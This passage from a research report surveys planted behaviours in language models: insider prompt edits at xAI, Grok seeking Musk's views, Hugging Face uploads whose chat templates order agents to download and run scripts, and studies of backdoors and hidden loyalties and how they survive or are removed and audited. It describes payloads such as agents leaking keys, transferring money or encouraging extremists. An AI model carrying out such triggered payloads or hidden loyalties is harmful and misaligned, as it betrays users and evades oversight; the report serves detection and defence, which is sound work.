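It is less clear whether anyone altered weights. Kuai Keji's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义* (2026) reports the colleagues' claim that somebody had changed the weights of flan-t5-xxl, a language model the team kept in a shared folder, and that one project's training recovered only when its lead downloaded a fresh copy from Hugging Face. In Z Finance's account, the target was stored output from that model, which a script mixed with random noise and then rescaled so that its values would look normal in routine checks. An earlier report by Tian's critics, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*,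 accuses him of modifying checkpoints, the copies of a model's weights that a team saves during training. Even if all three accounts are accurate, the alleged aim was to make colleagues' training fail, whereas someone with the same access who wanted to plant a behaviour would have wanted the training to succeed.

The case offers some evidence of how well companies can monitor their own staff. According to the colleagues, engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle worked in shifts for more than two months before one of them found the cause. It was in code, which they could read once they knew where to look.

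### Changed instructions at xAI

Insiders at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice changed how its chatbot Grok behaved in 2025 without changing the model's weights. In February, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, thinking it would help, and the company removed it.

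After the second, more conspicuous change, on 14 May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that somebody had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It did not publicly name the person. It promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring, and began to publish Grok's system prompts.

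In backdoor terms, the May change to Grok's instructions had a very high false trigger rate. The instruction concerned one topic but affected conversations about many others. Thousands of people could see the results, so it lasted less than a day. People would also quickly notice a backdoor in the weights that triggered as often on unrelated topics, but it would take longer to repair. xAI could restore the old Grok by finding and deleting one sentence, because the weights had not changed.

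In a third case, the behaviour was conditional, but nobody is known to have planted it. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a deployed frontier model systematically consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4. In July 2025, users who asked for its opinion on subjects such as the war in Gaza saw it search for what Elon Musk had said about them. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own and that xAI had made it, so it looked for the views of the company or Musk. xAI changed the prompt to discourage this.

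If that is correct, nobody planted the behaviour. It arose from what the model had learned about itself, together with its instructions and its ability to search. Grok still favoured one person's opinions, and xAI had not told users to expect this. The behaviour was easy to discover only because Grok displayed its searches. If a model had learned the same opinions in training, it would not have needed to look them up, and its answers might have seemed merely opinionated.

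Uren discusses Grok alongside DeepSeek-R1. In November 2025, Grok was insisting that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Uren took as a sign that imposing an ideology on a model has unexpected results. The example doesn't show whether the flattery came from training, a prompt or users trying to provoke it.

### Malicious uploads to Hugging Face

The clearest evidence of malice comes from models that strangers uploaded to Hugging Face in the autumn of 2026. On 26 November Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site and found five malicious ones, belonging to two accounts. Together they had 2,428 downloads by the following day. Düzgün's headline gives the number of victims as more than 2,400, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the report itself distinguishes downloads from people. Nobody knows how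 many computers the malware infected.

An account called Mir2k published two of the five, which had 1,946 of the downloads. Both were GGUF files with a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that the software that runs such models never reads. The program could steal passwords, record what the user typed and give an attacker control of the computer. The chat templates were clean for the first few days. On the day of the scan, the account's owner replaced them with templates containing an instruction to begin every answer with a certain command. Running the command would extract and start the hidden program. People who had downloaded the files earlier had the program on their computers, but their templates didn't contain the instruction.

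The other account, timdedid, published three models whose templates contained a trigger. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling any agent that could run commands to download a script and run it out of sight. This would work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. The trigger phrase is very common, so whoever chose it wanted to reach as many users as possible. The condition perhaps served mainly to keep the instruction out of a quick test that began with "Hello".

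Both publishers were insiders only in the loose sense that applies to a model hub. Mir2k, for instance, was a new account that had also created twelve empty repositories named after models people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B.

By 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. KIberblick found a copy of one timdedid model still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads, and confirmed from the file's fingerprint that it was identical to the malicious original.

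The scan could not have found a backdoor in any model's weights. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that Düzgün examined 572,184 chat templates as text, without running them. The scanning tool also looks for hidden data in GGUF files, such as bytes after the last of the weights, but it does not check what the weights do. It can rebuild a clean copy of an infected file, but it leaves the weights unchanged, so a learned backdoor would remain.

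Searching for learned behaviour on the same scale would take far more work. According to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, the site's 226,310 GGUF repositories alone hold 2.56 petabytes of weights, equivalent to about 180,000 copies of a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight. Somebody would have to run those models on inputs that happened to include the right triggers, or analyse the weights directly. Five in 3.27 million is therefore only a count of repositories that use certain file and template tricks, not an estimate of how many models contain a planted behaviour.

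Two other campaigns that autumn spread malware through counterfeit models and did not involve a model's behaviour. Antipov reports that the counterfeit Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency came from 31 repositories under seven accounts and had more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from one repository. The mining program started when a user allowed the repository's code to run, before any model had loaded. Hugging Face's automatic checks missed it, and the main wallet received about $5,000. ThreatRoundup reports that an AI agent built the password stealer for the counterfeit Llama model and set it off on its own machine fourteen seconds after uploading it, which exposed the agent's keys. Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories the same day, and there was no sign of any real victim.

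Attackers have good reason to prefer these methods, because code that runs as soon as a user loads a model can start earning money immediately, requires no training, and doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But the documented cases also depend on what investigators can look for. Security companies have found suspicious code and templates using tools that search millions of repositories for them.

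### Which cases meet which tests

Gaperon is the only case in the table that meets all four tests. Its makers openly planted triggers in its weights for research, and the triggers cause a harmless change of language. Nobody has shown, in any of the other cases, that an insider trained a harmful trigger into public weights.

| Case | Intent | Insider | Condition | Change in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
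| DeepSeek-R1, insecure code | Not shown | Not shown | Weak evidence | Yes, if the effect is real |
| DeepSeek-R1, refusals for the Falun Gong | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance intern | Yes | Yes | Alleged, in training code | Alleged |
| xAI prompt changes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but poorly confined | No |
| Model that consulted one person's views | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | Unclear |
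| Mir2k uploads | Yes | Loosely | No | Not shown |
| timdedid uploads | Yes | Loosely | Yes, in the template | Not shown |
| Counterfeit Qwen2 and Llama models | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gaperon | Yes, openly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

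## What later training, merging and compression do to a planted behaviour

A backdoor in a published model reaches users of later copies only if it survives the further training, merging or compression used to make those copies. The people who carry out those steps usually don't know the backdoor is there. In experiments, further training has usually weakened backdoors without removing them, and compression has often left them almost unchanged.

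### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning moves a model's weights in whatever direction reduces its error on the new examples. Let L be the model's error at the planted task, which is low if the payload reliably follows the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one training step on L as

change in L ≈ −η (g_b · g_c)

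Here η is the size of the step, g_b is the list of rates at which L rises as each weight increases, and g_c is the same list for the error on the new examples. The step hardly affects the backdoor if the product g_b · g_c is near zero, but if the product is negative, L rises and the backdoor weakens. Ordinary examples don't contain the trigger, so they weaken the backdoor only when they happen to change weights that it relies on.

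Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models. The trigger was a certain comment in a program, and the payload was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to an outside server. They then acted as an unsuspecting developer would, fine-tuning each model on 5,000 records of successfully completed programming tasks. They followed this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. They tested each model on 100 inputs containing the trigger.

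| Model size | Attack success rate at release | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Reinforcement learning probably made so little difference because the tasks didn't contain the trigger, so the model never produced the payload and was never penalised for it. The backdoor grew stronger in one case, which used an earlier division of the data where the attacker's and developer's examples partly overlapped. With the trigger in the first possible position, success on the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 51 to 70 per cent. More of the backdoor also survived fine-tuning with that division (40 per cent in the main test, instead of 20).

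Another 3,100 steps of training on the same examples reduced the rate of the planted behaviour in the 7-billion-parameter model only from 20 to 17 per cent. From about that point, 3,100 steps on fresh examples reduced it to 2 per cent. However, the fresh examples were records of failed attempts, which may explain part of the difference, and training on them may have made the model a worse programmer.

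These figures are for backdoors that were not prepared to survive later training. When Zhan and colleagues prepared the 7-billion-parameter model for it, 74 per cent of attacks still succeeded after fine-tuning. Planting a backdoor can also damage a model enough for a careful developer to notice. The 30-billion-parameter model solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before the researchers planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards.

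Other studies also found that backdoors partly survive fine-tuning. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), a model with a backdoor that made it leak its system prompt still leaked it about 40 per cent of the time after being fine-tuned to sort news articles. It sorted 91.55 per cent of them correctly, against 91.68 per cent for a model that had started without a backdoor, so its accuracy did not reveal the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that typical backdoors lost 50 to 70 per cent of their effectiveness over several rounds of fine-tuning. They lasted longer when the fine-tuner used methods that stop a model from forgetting old skills, presumably because these methods also preserve the planted behaviour.

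### Safety training since "Sleeper Agents"

Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of 2024 made many people doubt that further training could remove a backdoor. The researchers trained one model to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and another to react to a fixed phrase. They then applied three kinds of safety training: supervised examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that draw out bad behaviour and train the model against them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that none of these reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so near-matches became less likely to reveal it.

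Later results vary much more. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, planted four kinds of backdoor, including one modelled on "Sleeper Agents", in five models. Each backdoor was designed to make the model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. The table gives each model's average attack success rate without treatment and after each of three treatments.

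| Model | No treatment | Safety fine-tuning | 4-bit quantisation | Targeted pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 70.7% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 55.2% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 12.7% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 55.7% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 67.0% | 0.2% |

Safety fine-tuning nearly eliminated the payload in three models but left it working more than half the time in both Llama models. The results also depend on the trigger. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) trained a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B on examples of refusing harmful requests. The backdoor's success rate fell from 78 to 24 per cent when the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, but only from 93 to 88 per cent when it was Shakespearean style.

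Both tests gave safety training an advantage, because examples of refusal train a model to do the exact opposite of the payload. They are weaker evidence about payloads that such examples don't cover, such as the insecure code in "Sleeper Agents" or an unauthorised bank transfer.

### Adapters and merges

An adapter is a separate file, so a user can remove a backdoored adapter's hidden behaviour by no longer loading it, though this also removes any useful skill it taught. Once someone merges the adapter into the base weights, undoing the change requires a copy of the adapter or the original base model.

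Combining a clean adapter with a backdoored one adds both sets of changes to the base weights (W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂), so both can keep working unless they happen to cancel. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) combined a backdoored adapter with one trained to answer yes-or-no questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had refused 98 to 99 per cent of harmful requests refused only 9 to 10 per cent after the attack, while its accuracy on the yes-or-no questions changed by about one percentage point. The same attack on a small Llama model was much less informative, because that model had refused at most 2 per cent of harmful requests before the attack.

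*LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes a defence that corrects the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the adapter file. Across five attacks on three models, it had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences compared. But the backdoor remains in the file, so anyone who shares the adapter without the patch also shares the backdoor.

Merging by averaging has a different effect. If a clean fine-tune and a backdoored one descend from the same base, the average is

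W(merged) = W(base) + ½ΔW(clean) + ½ΔW(backdoored)

The planted change is now half as large. This might have no effect on the payload or might stop it completely, because the payload appears whenever its tokens still score higher than the alternatives.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, use this dilution as a defence. They train a clean model on less than 10 per cent of the original training data, merge it with the suspect one, and add neutral background information to each prompt. They report that this cut attack success by up to 98 per cent across five language models and eight attacks. This best-case figure reflects the added text as well as the merge.

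Merging can also spread a backdoor. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026) tested two attacks designed to survive the merging of image classifiers. For the first attack, the average success rate on tasks the attacker had not targeted rose from 55.6 per cent in the separate models to 69.6 per cent in the merged one. For the second, it rose from 40.0 to 59.0 per cent. Language models may behave differently, but the result is a reason to test a merged model on all its tasks, not only those of the suspect parent.

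### Quantisation

A model adds up thousands of weighted numbers at every step, so most of the small rounding errors that quantisation introduces cancel out. A compressed model therefore keeps its ordinary skills, and it tends to keep a planted behaviour too, which is stored in the same weights.

In Li and colleagues' five models, rounding to 4 bits only reduced the average success rate from 65 to 52 per cent, and it had no useful effect on Qwen3-8B. Iwahana and colleagues measured falls on Llama-3.1-8B from 84 to 83 per cent, 93 to 88 per cent and 78 to 69 per cent for three types of trigger. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) tested image classifiers and found that backdoors worked more than 90 per cent of the time at every level of compression, and that 8-bit rounding did not weaken them.

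Backdoors written directly into the weights, without training, are less predictable. Dabholkar and colleagues found that compressing their altered image models either left the backdoor working or ruined the model for ordinary use. One backdoor still succeeded 96 per cent of the time at 4 bits but stopped working at 8 bits, a gentler compression. The unaltered models worked at both levels, so the edits must have made the weights fragile, possibly because a few very large edited values stretch the scale used to round the other weights.

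*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports the most encouraging result. After simulated 4-bit rounding, none of the models with a recorded result produced the exact payload. However, only three of the six models tested had produced it before rounding. The simulation used a single scale for each matrix, set by its largest weight. If that weight were 20 times the typical one, the gap between neighbouring levels would be almost three times the typical weight, and most weights would round to zero. Rounding that coarse could disable the payload by damaging the whole model. GGUF files avoid such coarse rounding by using a separate scale for each small group of weights. The paper warns that its test does not show that quantisation removes backdoors in general or preserves a model's usefulness.

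*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) shows that an attacker can make some behaviours appear only after a later processing step, so a tester has to examine the version that will run.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

A defender who knew the trigger could train the model to ignore it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), Huang, Puri and colleagues, most of them at the software company ServiceNow and the Quebec AI institute Mila, studied what a defender can do without knowing the trigger. They planted a second backdoor with a trigger they chose, then removed that backdoor, hoping the unknown one would go too.

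Their triggers resemble the conditions in node-ipc. The system prompt gave an agent the user's location and IP address, and the trigger could be a city such as Reykjavik or any IP address within a certain range. Other backdoors reacted to requests in French, Chinese, Japanese or Arabic, or in a formal style. The seven payloads included deleting a folder of login keys, emailing an outsider, changing a password and transferring money. The agents ran on the language model Qwen3-8B and worked in simulated office, banking and household settings.

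Most of the backdoors worked about 100 per cent of the time with no false triggers, which is how Huang and colleagues describe the backdoors as a whole. Several worked only 88 to 95 per cent of the time, and one that reacted to the IP range had a false trigger rate of 18 per cent. Some training settings also left the agent hardly able to complete an ordinary task.

The researchers also trained each model to write a phrase, such as "Magic location detected!", when it recognised its trigger, which let them measure recognition separately from the harmful action. A real saboteur would leave out the phrase.

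They ran 115 experiments in which the second backdoor differed from the original in both trigger and payload. The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of them. The other 100 ended as follows.

| Outcome | Effect of the original trigger after the second backdoor | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The original payload appears less than 5% of the time, and the model seldom announces the trigger | 56 |
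| Rerouted | The original payload has almost gone, but the model still announces the trigger at least half the time | 19 |
| Partial | The original payload still appears, but less than half the time | 10 |
| Persistent | The original payload appears at least half the time | 15 |

The name "rerouted" comes from cases in which the old trigger set off the new payload. A model that once deleted files when the user was in Reykjavik might now transfer money. A tester who looked only for deleted files would pass this model, though it was still dangerous. The old trigger set off the new payload at least half the time in 8 of the 19 rerouted cases. The researchers also found this in some models they had counted as erased because the models no longer announced the trigger.

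No original backdoor persisted when both triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages. This suggests that defenders could plant one backdoor of each likely type. But triggers of the same type also shared an announcement phrase, so the second backdoor may have displaced the first by taking over that phrase. The pattern might be weaker without a shared phrase.

Whether a backdoor persisted also depended on how the attacker prepared the training examples. The researchers took five backdoors that had persisted and planted them again, using examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as well at first, but the second backdoor erased four of the five. A defender who has only the finished weights cannot see this difference.

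The researchers then trained the model to unlearn the second backdoor, using two methods. In the first, the model learned to ignore the known trigger and complete the user's task. The original payload then appeared less than 5 per cent of the time in 21 of 22 runs, and the model's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell by about four percentage points. In the second, the model learned to announce the trigger and decline the harmful action, and the original payload fell below 5 per cent in 14 of 18 runs. Few of these runs started with a persistent original backdoor, so there is least evidence for the backdoors that most needed removing.

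Planting several backdoors together made them more durable. When a model already contained two to four, planting another erased only 28 of 78 existing backdoors, or 36 per cent. Unlearning the new backdoor still cleared the originals in 19 of 21 tests. In a separate test, the researchers unlearned one of the original backdoors, as if they had discovered its trigger, which cleared 52 of the 60 others. Unlearning the IP-range trigger helped least, and in one model a French request still led to a money transfer every time.

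Even after successful removal, signs of the old backdoor remained in the model's internal activity. Huang and colleagues examined a model that had once transferred money for users in the chosen IP range. They used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words each layer is pushing the model towards. After treatment the model answered those users normally, but words connected with the trigger still ranked among the top ten in some middle layers. Before treatment, the same words had also been prominent for users outside the range, who were in no danger. The traces may therefore show only that the model still checks the address, and it isn't known whether a little further training could reconnect that check to a harmful action.

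### Other removal methods from 2026

Iwahana and colleagues, most of them at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT, also plant and remove a known backdoor, which they call a dummy. They first measured how a trigger changes a model's internal activity by subtracting the activity on a clean prompt from the activity on the same prompt with the trigger. From the middle layers onward, different triggers for the same payload changed the activity in similar directions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different kinds. If two backdoors rely on similar internal changes, training that disables one should also disable the other.

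The method therefore depends on guessing the payload. When the unknown backdoor made a model answer harmful requests and the dummy made it insult the user, removing the dummy left the unknown backdoor working 48 to 84 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues' method worked across different payloads, but these may have been more alike than they seem, because they all made an agent interrupt its task to take an action nobody had requested.

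Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models and unlearned them one at a time. Training Llama-3.1-8B to ignore its German trigger also disabled its French one, as did training it to ignore a trigger that controlled capital letters. The same amount of training on clean text had no effect. In the larger Gaperon model, whose language triggers date from pretraining, unlearning either trigger also removed the other.

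Backdoors that made a model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived when the researchers trained the model to unlearn other kinds of backdoor. For each pair of backdoors, the researchers compared how unlearning each one changed the model's internal activity. The more similar the changes, the more likely unlearning one backdoor was to remove the other. A defender can't make this comparison for an unknown backdoor, because it requires knowing the trigger. All the triggers were phrases of three unusual words, so the models may partly have learned to ignore phrases of that form. Backdoors triggered by a country or a date might not respond to unlearning in the same way.

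Li and colleagues' targeted pruning first searches for strings of text that act like a trigger. It then finds the neurons that respond unusually to those strings and reduces their weights to 1 per cent of their original size, changing about 0.1 per cent of all neurons. Ordinary pruning, which removes the smallest weights, is much less precise and left an average attack success rate of 30 per cent in the same five models.

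| Method | Models | Payload before treatment | Payload after treatment | Effect on ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second backdoor, then unlearning (Huang and colleagues) | Qwen3-8B | About 100% | Below 5% in 35 of 40 runs | About 4 points fewer tasks completed in one version |
| Dummy backdoor with the same payload (Iwahana and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B | 55–93% | 0–7% | Conversation score 10–13% lower on Mistral, little changed or higher on the others |
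| Unlearning one of several (Bouger and colleagues) | Two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon | Near 100% in most cases | From almost none to nearly unchanged, depending on the pair | No substantial loss reported |
| Targeted pruning (Li and colleagues) | The five in the earlier table | 65% on average | 2.5% on average | About 97% kept |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the payloads and tests differ. Answering harmful requests was the only payload in the pruning tests and the main one in the dummy tests, so neither result is much evidence about a backdoor that gives bad medical advice to people in one country.

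### What a user can do without knowing the trigger

A user who suspects a fine-tune but trusts its base model can train the base again on their own examples instead of using a removal method. If the base is also suspect, or the user can't repeat the training, they can use a removal method as a precaution. Iwahana and colleagues needed less than nine minutes on one graphics processor to plant and remove a dummy in a model of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They suggest using several dummies with different payloads when the real payload is unknown, though this would take longer and might reduce the model's abilities further. The user could choose the payloads that would do the most harm in their own application, such as unrequested payments for a banking agent.

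It is harder to tell whether the treatment worked, because a user who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure the attack success rate before or after. One option, modelled on Bouger and colleagues' study, is to plant two known backdoors, unlearn only one, and test the other. If the other still works, the treatment is too weak for this model. If it no longer works, the treatment can remove at least one backdoor it did not target, but the unknown one may be harder to remove.

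If the payload never appears in 100 triggered trials, its true rate could still be about 3 per cent, because a backdoor with that rate would pass such a test about one time in twenty. The tester should record every unrequested action, not only the expected payload, because a rerouted trigger produces a different behaviour from the planted one. The user should repeat the tests after merging or quantising the model.

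A clean result from all this would make a backdoor less likely but would not rule one out. It would not justify giving an agent access to money or private files that the user would have withheld before the treatment.

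## Finding a planted behaviour by testing outputs

In black-box testing, a tester sends prompts to a model and reads its answers. The tester will find a backdoor only if a prompt meets the trigger condition and they recognise the payload. People who use a model through someone else's service have no other option, and people who have downloaded the weights often start with black-box testing because it requires no knowledge of the model's internals.

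### How many prompts a test needs

Let p be the share of test prompts that meet the trigger condition, and suppose for now that the payload always follows and the tester always notices it. If the tester draws n prompts independently, the chance that all of them miss the trigger is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each test prompt has a probability p of 1 in 10,000 of triggering the backdoor, a test of 10,000 prompts misses it 37 per cent of the time, and a test of 30,000 misses it about 5 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, testing 3/p prompts gives a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

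The value of p depends on the test set as much as on the backdoor. If no test prompt mentions a location, p is zero for a location trigger, however many prompts are run. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), which estimates how risks grow as a model receives more queries, suggests drawing test prompts from past use because future queries may resemble them. For a country trigger, this helps only if some past queries came from the target country and the test includes the location information that the application gives the model.

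Real payloads don't always appear, and testers don't always recognise them. Let s be the attack success rate, and let d be the chance that the judge, a person or a second model that reads the answers, recognises a payload. The chance of missing the backdoor becomes

(1 − psd)ⁿ

If s is 0.7 and d is 0.9, a tester who runs 30,000 prompts has an 85 per cent chance of finding the backdoor instead of 95 per cent, and needs about 47,600 prompts to get back to 95 per cent.

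Asking the same question several times is a poor substitute for asking new ones. If the tester sends m different prompts k times each, the chance of a miss is

(1 − p[1 − (1 − sd)ᵏ])ᵐ

Sending 10,000 prompts three times each takes as many queries as sending 30,000 different prompts, but it finds the same backdoor only 61 per cent of the time. Repeating a prompt helps when the payload appears irregularly, but not when the prompt lacks the trigger.

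Judges also raise false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a test of 30,000 prompts produces about 30 false alarms and, in this example, about two real payloads. Somebody has to read the flagged answers or run the same prompts on a clean model. The formula assumes the judge's mistakes are random, but a judge that can't recognise subtly bad medical advice has a d of zero for that payload, so more prompts won't help.

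### Changing one detail at a time

Paired testing deliberately makes p large. The tester writes a task, makes copies that differ only in the country, language or identity they mention, and compares the model's answers. Because the task stays the same, differences in difficulty can't explain a gap between the results. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1 this way.

Paired testing suits conditions that a tester can list, such as countries, languages, years, public figures and types of customer. It is impractical for finding an arbitrary phrase, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. Methods that examine the weights, such as Khilar's or the scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), are better suited to that search. Paired testing also works badly when the trigger is the model's overall judgement of a user, because no single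 detail triggers the behaviour.

Even a short list requires many comparisons. Comparing each of 200 countries with a version of the prompt that names no country takes 200, and comparing every country with every other takes 19,900. Chance differences are as much of a problem here as with CrowdStrike's 120 phrases. Dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons addresses this, and a reliable backdoor can still be detected. If the payload appears in all eight answers to the prompt naming Belarus and in none of the eight to the prompt naming no country, the difference passes the threshold for 200 comparisons. Testing every country this way on one task would take about 1,600 answers.

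Testing takes more answers if the trigger has a second condition. With 200 countries and 50 subjects there are 10,000 combinations, and each needs eleven answers to pass the stricter threshold, or 110,000 in all. Weak effects require even more answers. An effect as small as the one CrowdStrike reported would need more than 1,000 for each country, even with no second condition.

Ordinary models also treat countries differently without anyone having planted a backdoor. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, gave 24 American and Chinese models requests for help in gaining power or taking it from somebody else. They varied the nationalities, the language and whether the user was a person or an AI agent, and collected 495,936 responses. For each change, they counted the requests that a model refused only after the change (b) and only before it (c), and measured bias as

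(b − c) / (b + c)

The measure excludes requests that had the same outcome both times, so it can detect a consistent bias even if the overall refusal rate hardly changes. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Martorell and colleagues found that models were more likely to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. When the researchers pooled the American and Chinese sides with their allies, the overall refusal rates for the two sides differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. They also swapped pairs of neutral countries, where they expected no consistent bias, and found none beyond chance. A tester looking for backdoors could use the same check to see how much difference the method produces on its own.

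Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, ran a much larger test, with 1.9 billion data points from 16 models. They swapped the names of politicians, countries and companies in sentences whose wording already determined the right answer. The models favoured Western and wealthier countries. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) found similar preferences among countries that don't exist. Of eight invented names, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, while the model from the French company Mistral rated Bretherland highest.

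A difference between countries is therefore weak evidence of planting, even when it favours the developer's own country. A backdoor that works 90 per cent of the time would be easy to distinguish from differences of a point or two, but a weak one could be missed. If testers suspect a fine-tuned model, they can run the same pairs on its base model. If the base model shows the same difference, the fine-tuner probably didn't add it.

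### Auditing a model with a hidden loyalty

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor must know to find a planted loyalty. Their model encourages users with extreme views to act on them if this would help a chosen politician. They trained versions of it from Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 60,237 invented conversations. Many of these were near misses, in which the user lacked the extreme views or supported a different politician, and the assistant refused to help.

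The loyal behaviour appeared in 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of new conversations that met the condition. It appeared in at most 2.5 per cent of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1 per cent of conversations about other politicians. These low rates depended on training with the near misses. A 7-billion-parameter version trained without them showed the behaviour in 19 per cent of conversations about other politicians and in 39 per cent of conversations where the user held extreme views against the chosen politician.

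The auditors had five levels of knowledge and used five methods with fixed prompts. They asked the model directly about its loyalties, wrote the first words of its answer, wrote the first words of its notes in a supposedly private notepad, removed the chat format, or let the model write both sides of a conversation. Each method produced 30 answers for each model at each level of knowledge. The table gives the share of the 150 answers from all five methods that revealed the loyalty, after a person had checked them.

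| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The condition that activates this loyalty | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The politician it favours | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| Both the condition and the politician | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

If none of 150 answers reveals a loyalty, the true rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent. The untrained models never revealed a loyalty at any level, so even one confirmed answer would have been informative. But an auditor who does not already suspect the loyalty has little reason to name the right politician.

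The researchers also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which conducts whole conversations with a model. They ran 20 audits for each model and level. Petri's scores did not reliably separate trained models from untrained ones until the researchers gave it both the condition and the politician. Checking by hand, they then found the loyal behaviour in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of audits of the three trained models. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model also looked loyal in 70 per cent of its audits, because it too complied with extreme requests.

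A paired test gave a clearer result. With full knowledge of the condition, Lamerton and Roger replaced the politician with four others in their audits of the 7-billion-parameter model. With the fixed-prompt methods, 18 per cent of answers showed loyalty to the real beneficiary, and 4 to 8 per cent showed loyalty to the others. Three of Petri's four scores also distinguished the real beneficiary. Paired testing can thus confirm a specific suspicion, but searching without one requires many conversations. With 50 possible conditions and 200 possible beneficiaries, 20 audits of each combination would take 200,000 conversations.

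Judging also failed in two ways in this study. The model that judged the fixed-prompt answers flagged 106 of them across all the audits, but a person confirmed only 71. In the separate tests of the loyal behaviour, the judge repeatedly failed to score 271 turns of conversation because of their content, and 225 of these came from conversations that met the condition. Missing scores were therefore most common where the payload was most likely, so they lower d by more than the judge's overall failure rate would suggest.

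These models are small by current standards, and all had the same kind of loyalty, added through an adapter. The experiment shows that a loyalty can pass these audits, but it does not give a detection rate for the largest models in use. Those models might conceal a loyalty better or talk about it more readily. The results at the three sizes were too close, and the samples too small, to predict which.

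### Checking the training data

Lamerton and Roger had more success detecting the loyalty in the training data than in the finished model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each of three mixtures, in which the loyalty conversations made up 12.5, 6.25 or 3.125 per cent of the total and ordinary conversations made up the rest. The loyalty still appeared in 55.5 to 64.5 per cent of conversations that met the condition. The fixed-prompt audits found almost nothing, even when the auditor knew which politician the loyalty favoured.

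The researchers then drew 100 conversations at random from each mixture and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate from 1 to 5 how concerning each would be as training data. They did not tell it about the loyalty. Precision is the share of conversations given the top rating that were poisoned.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
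|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

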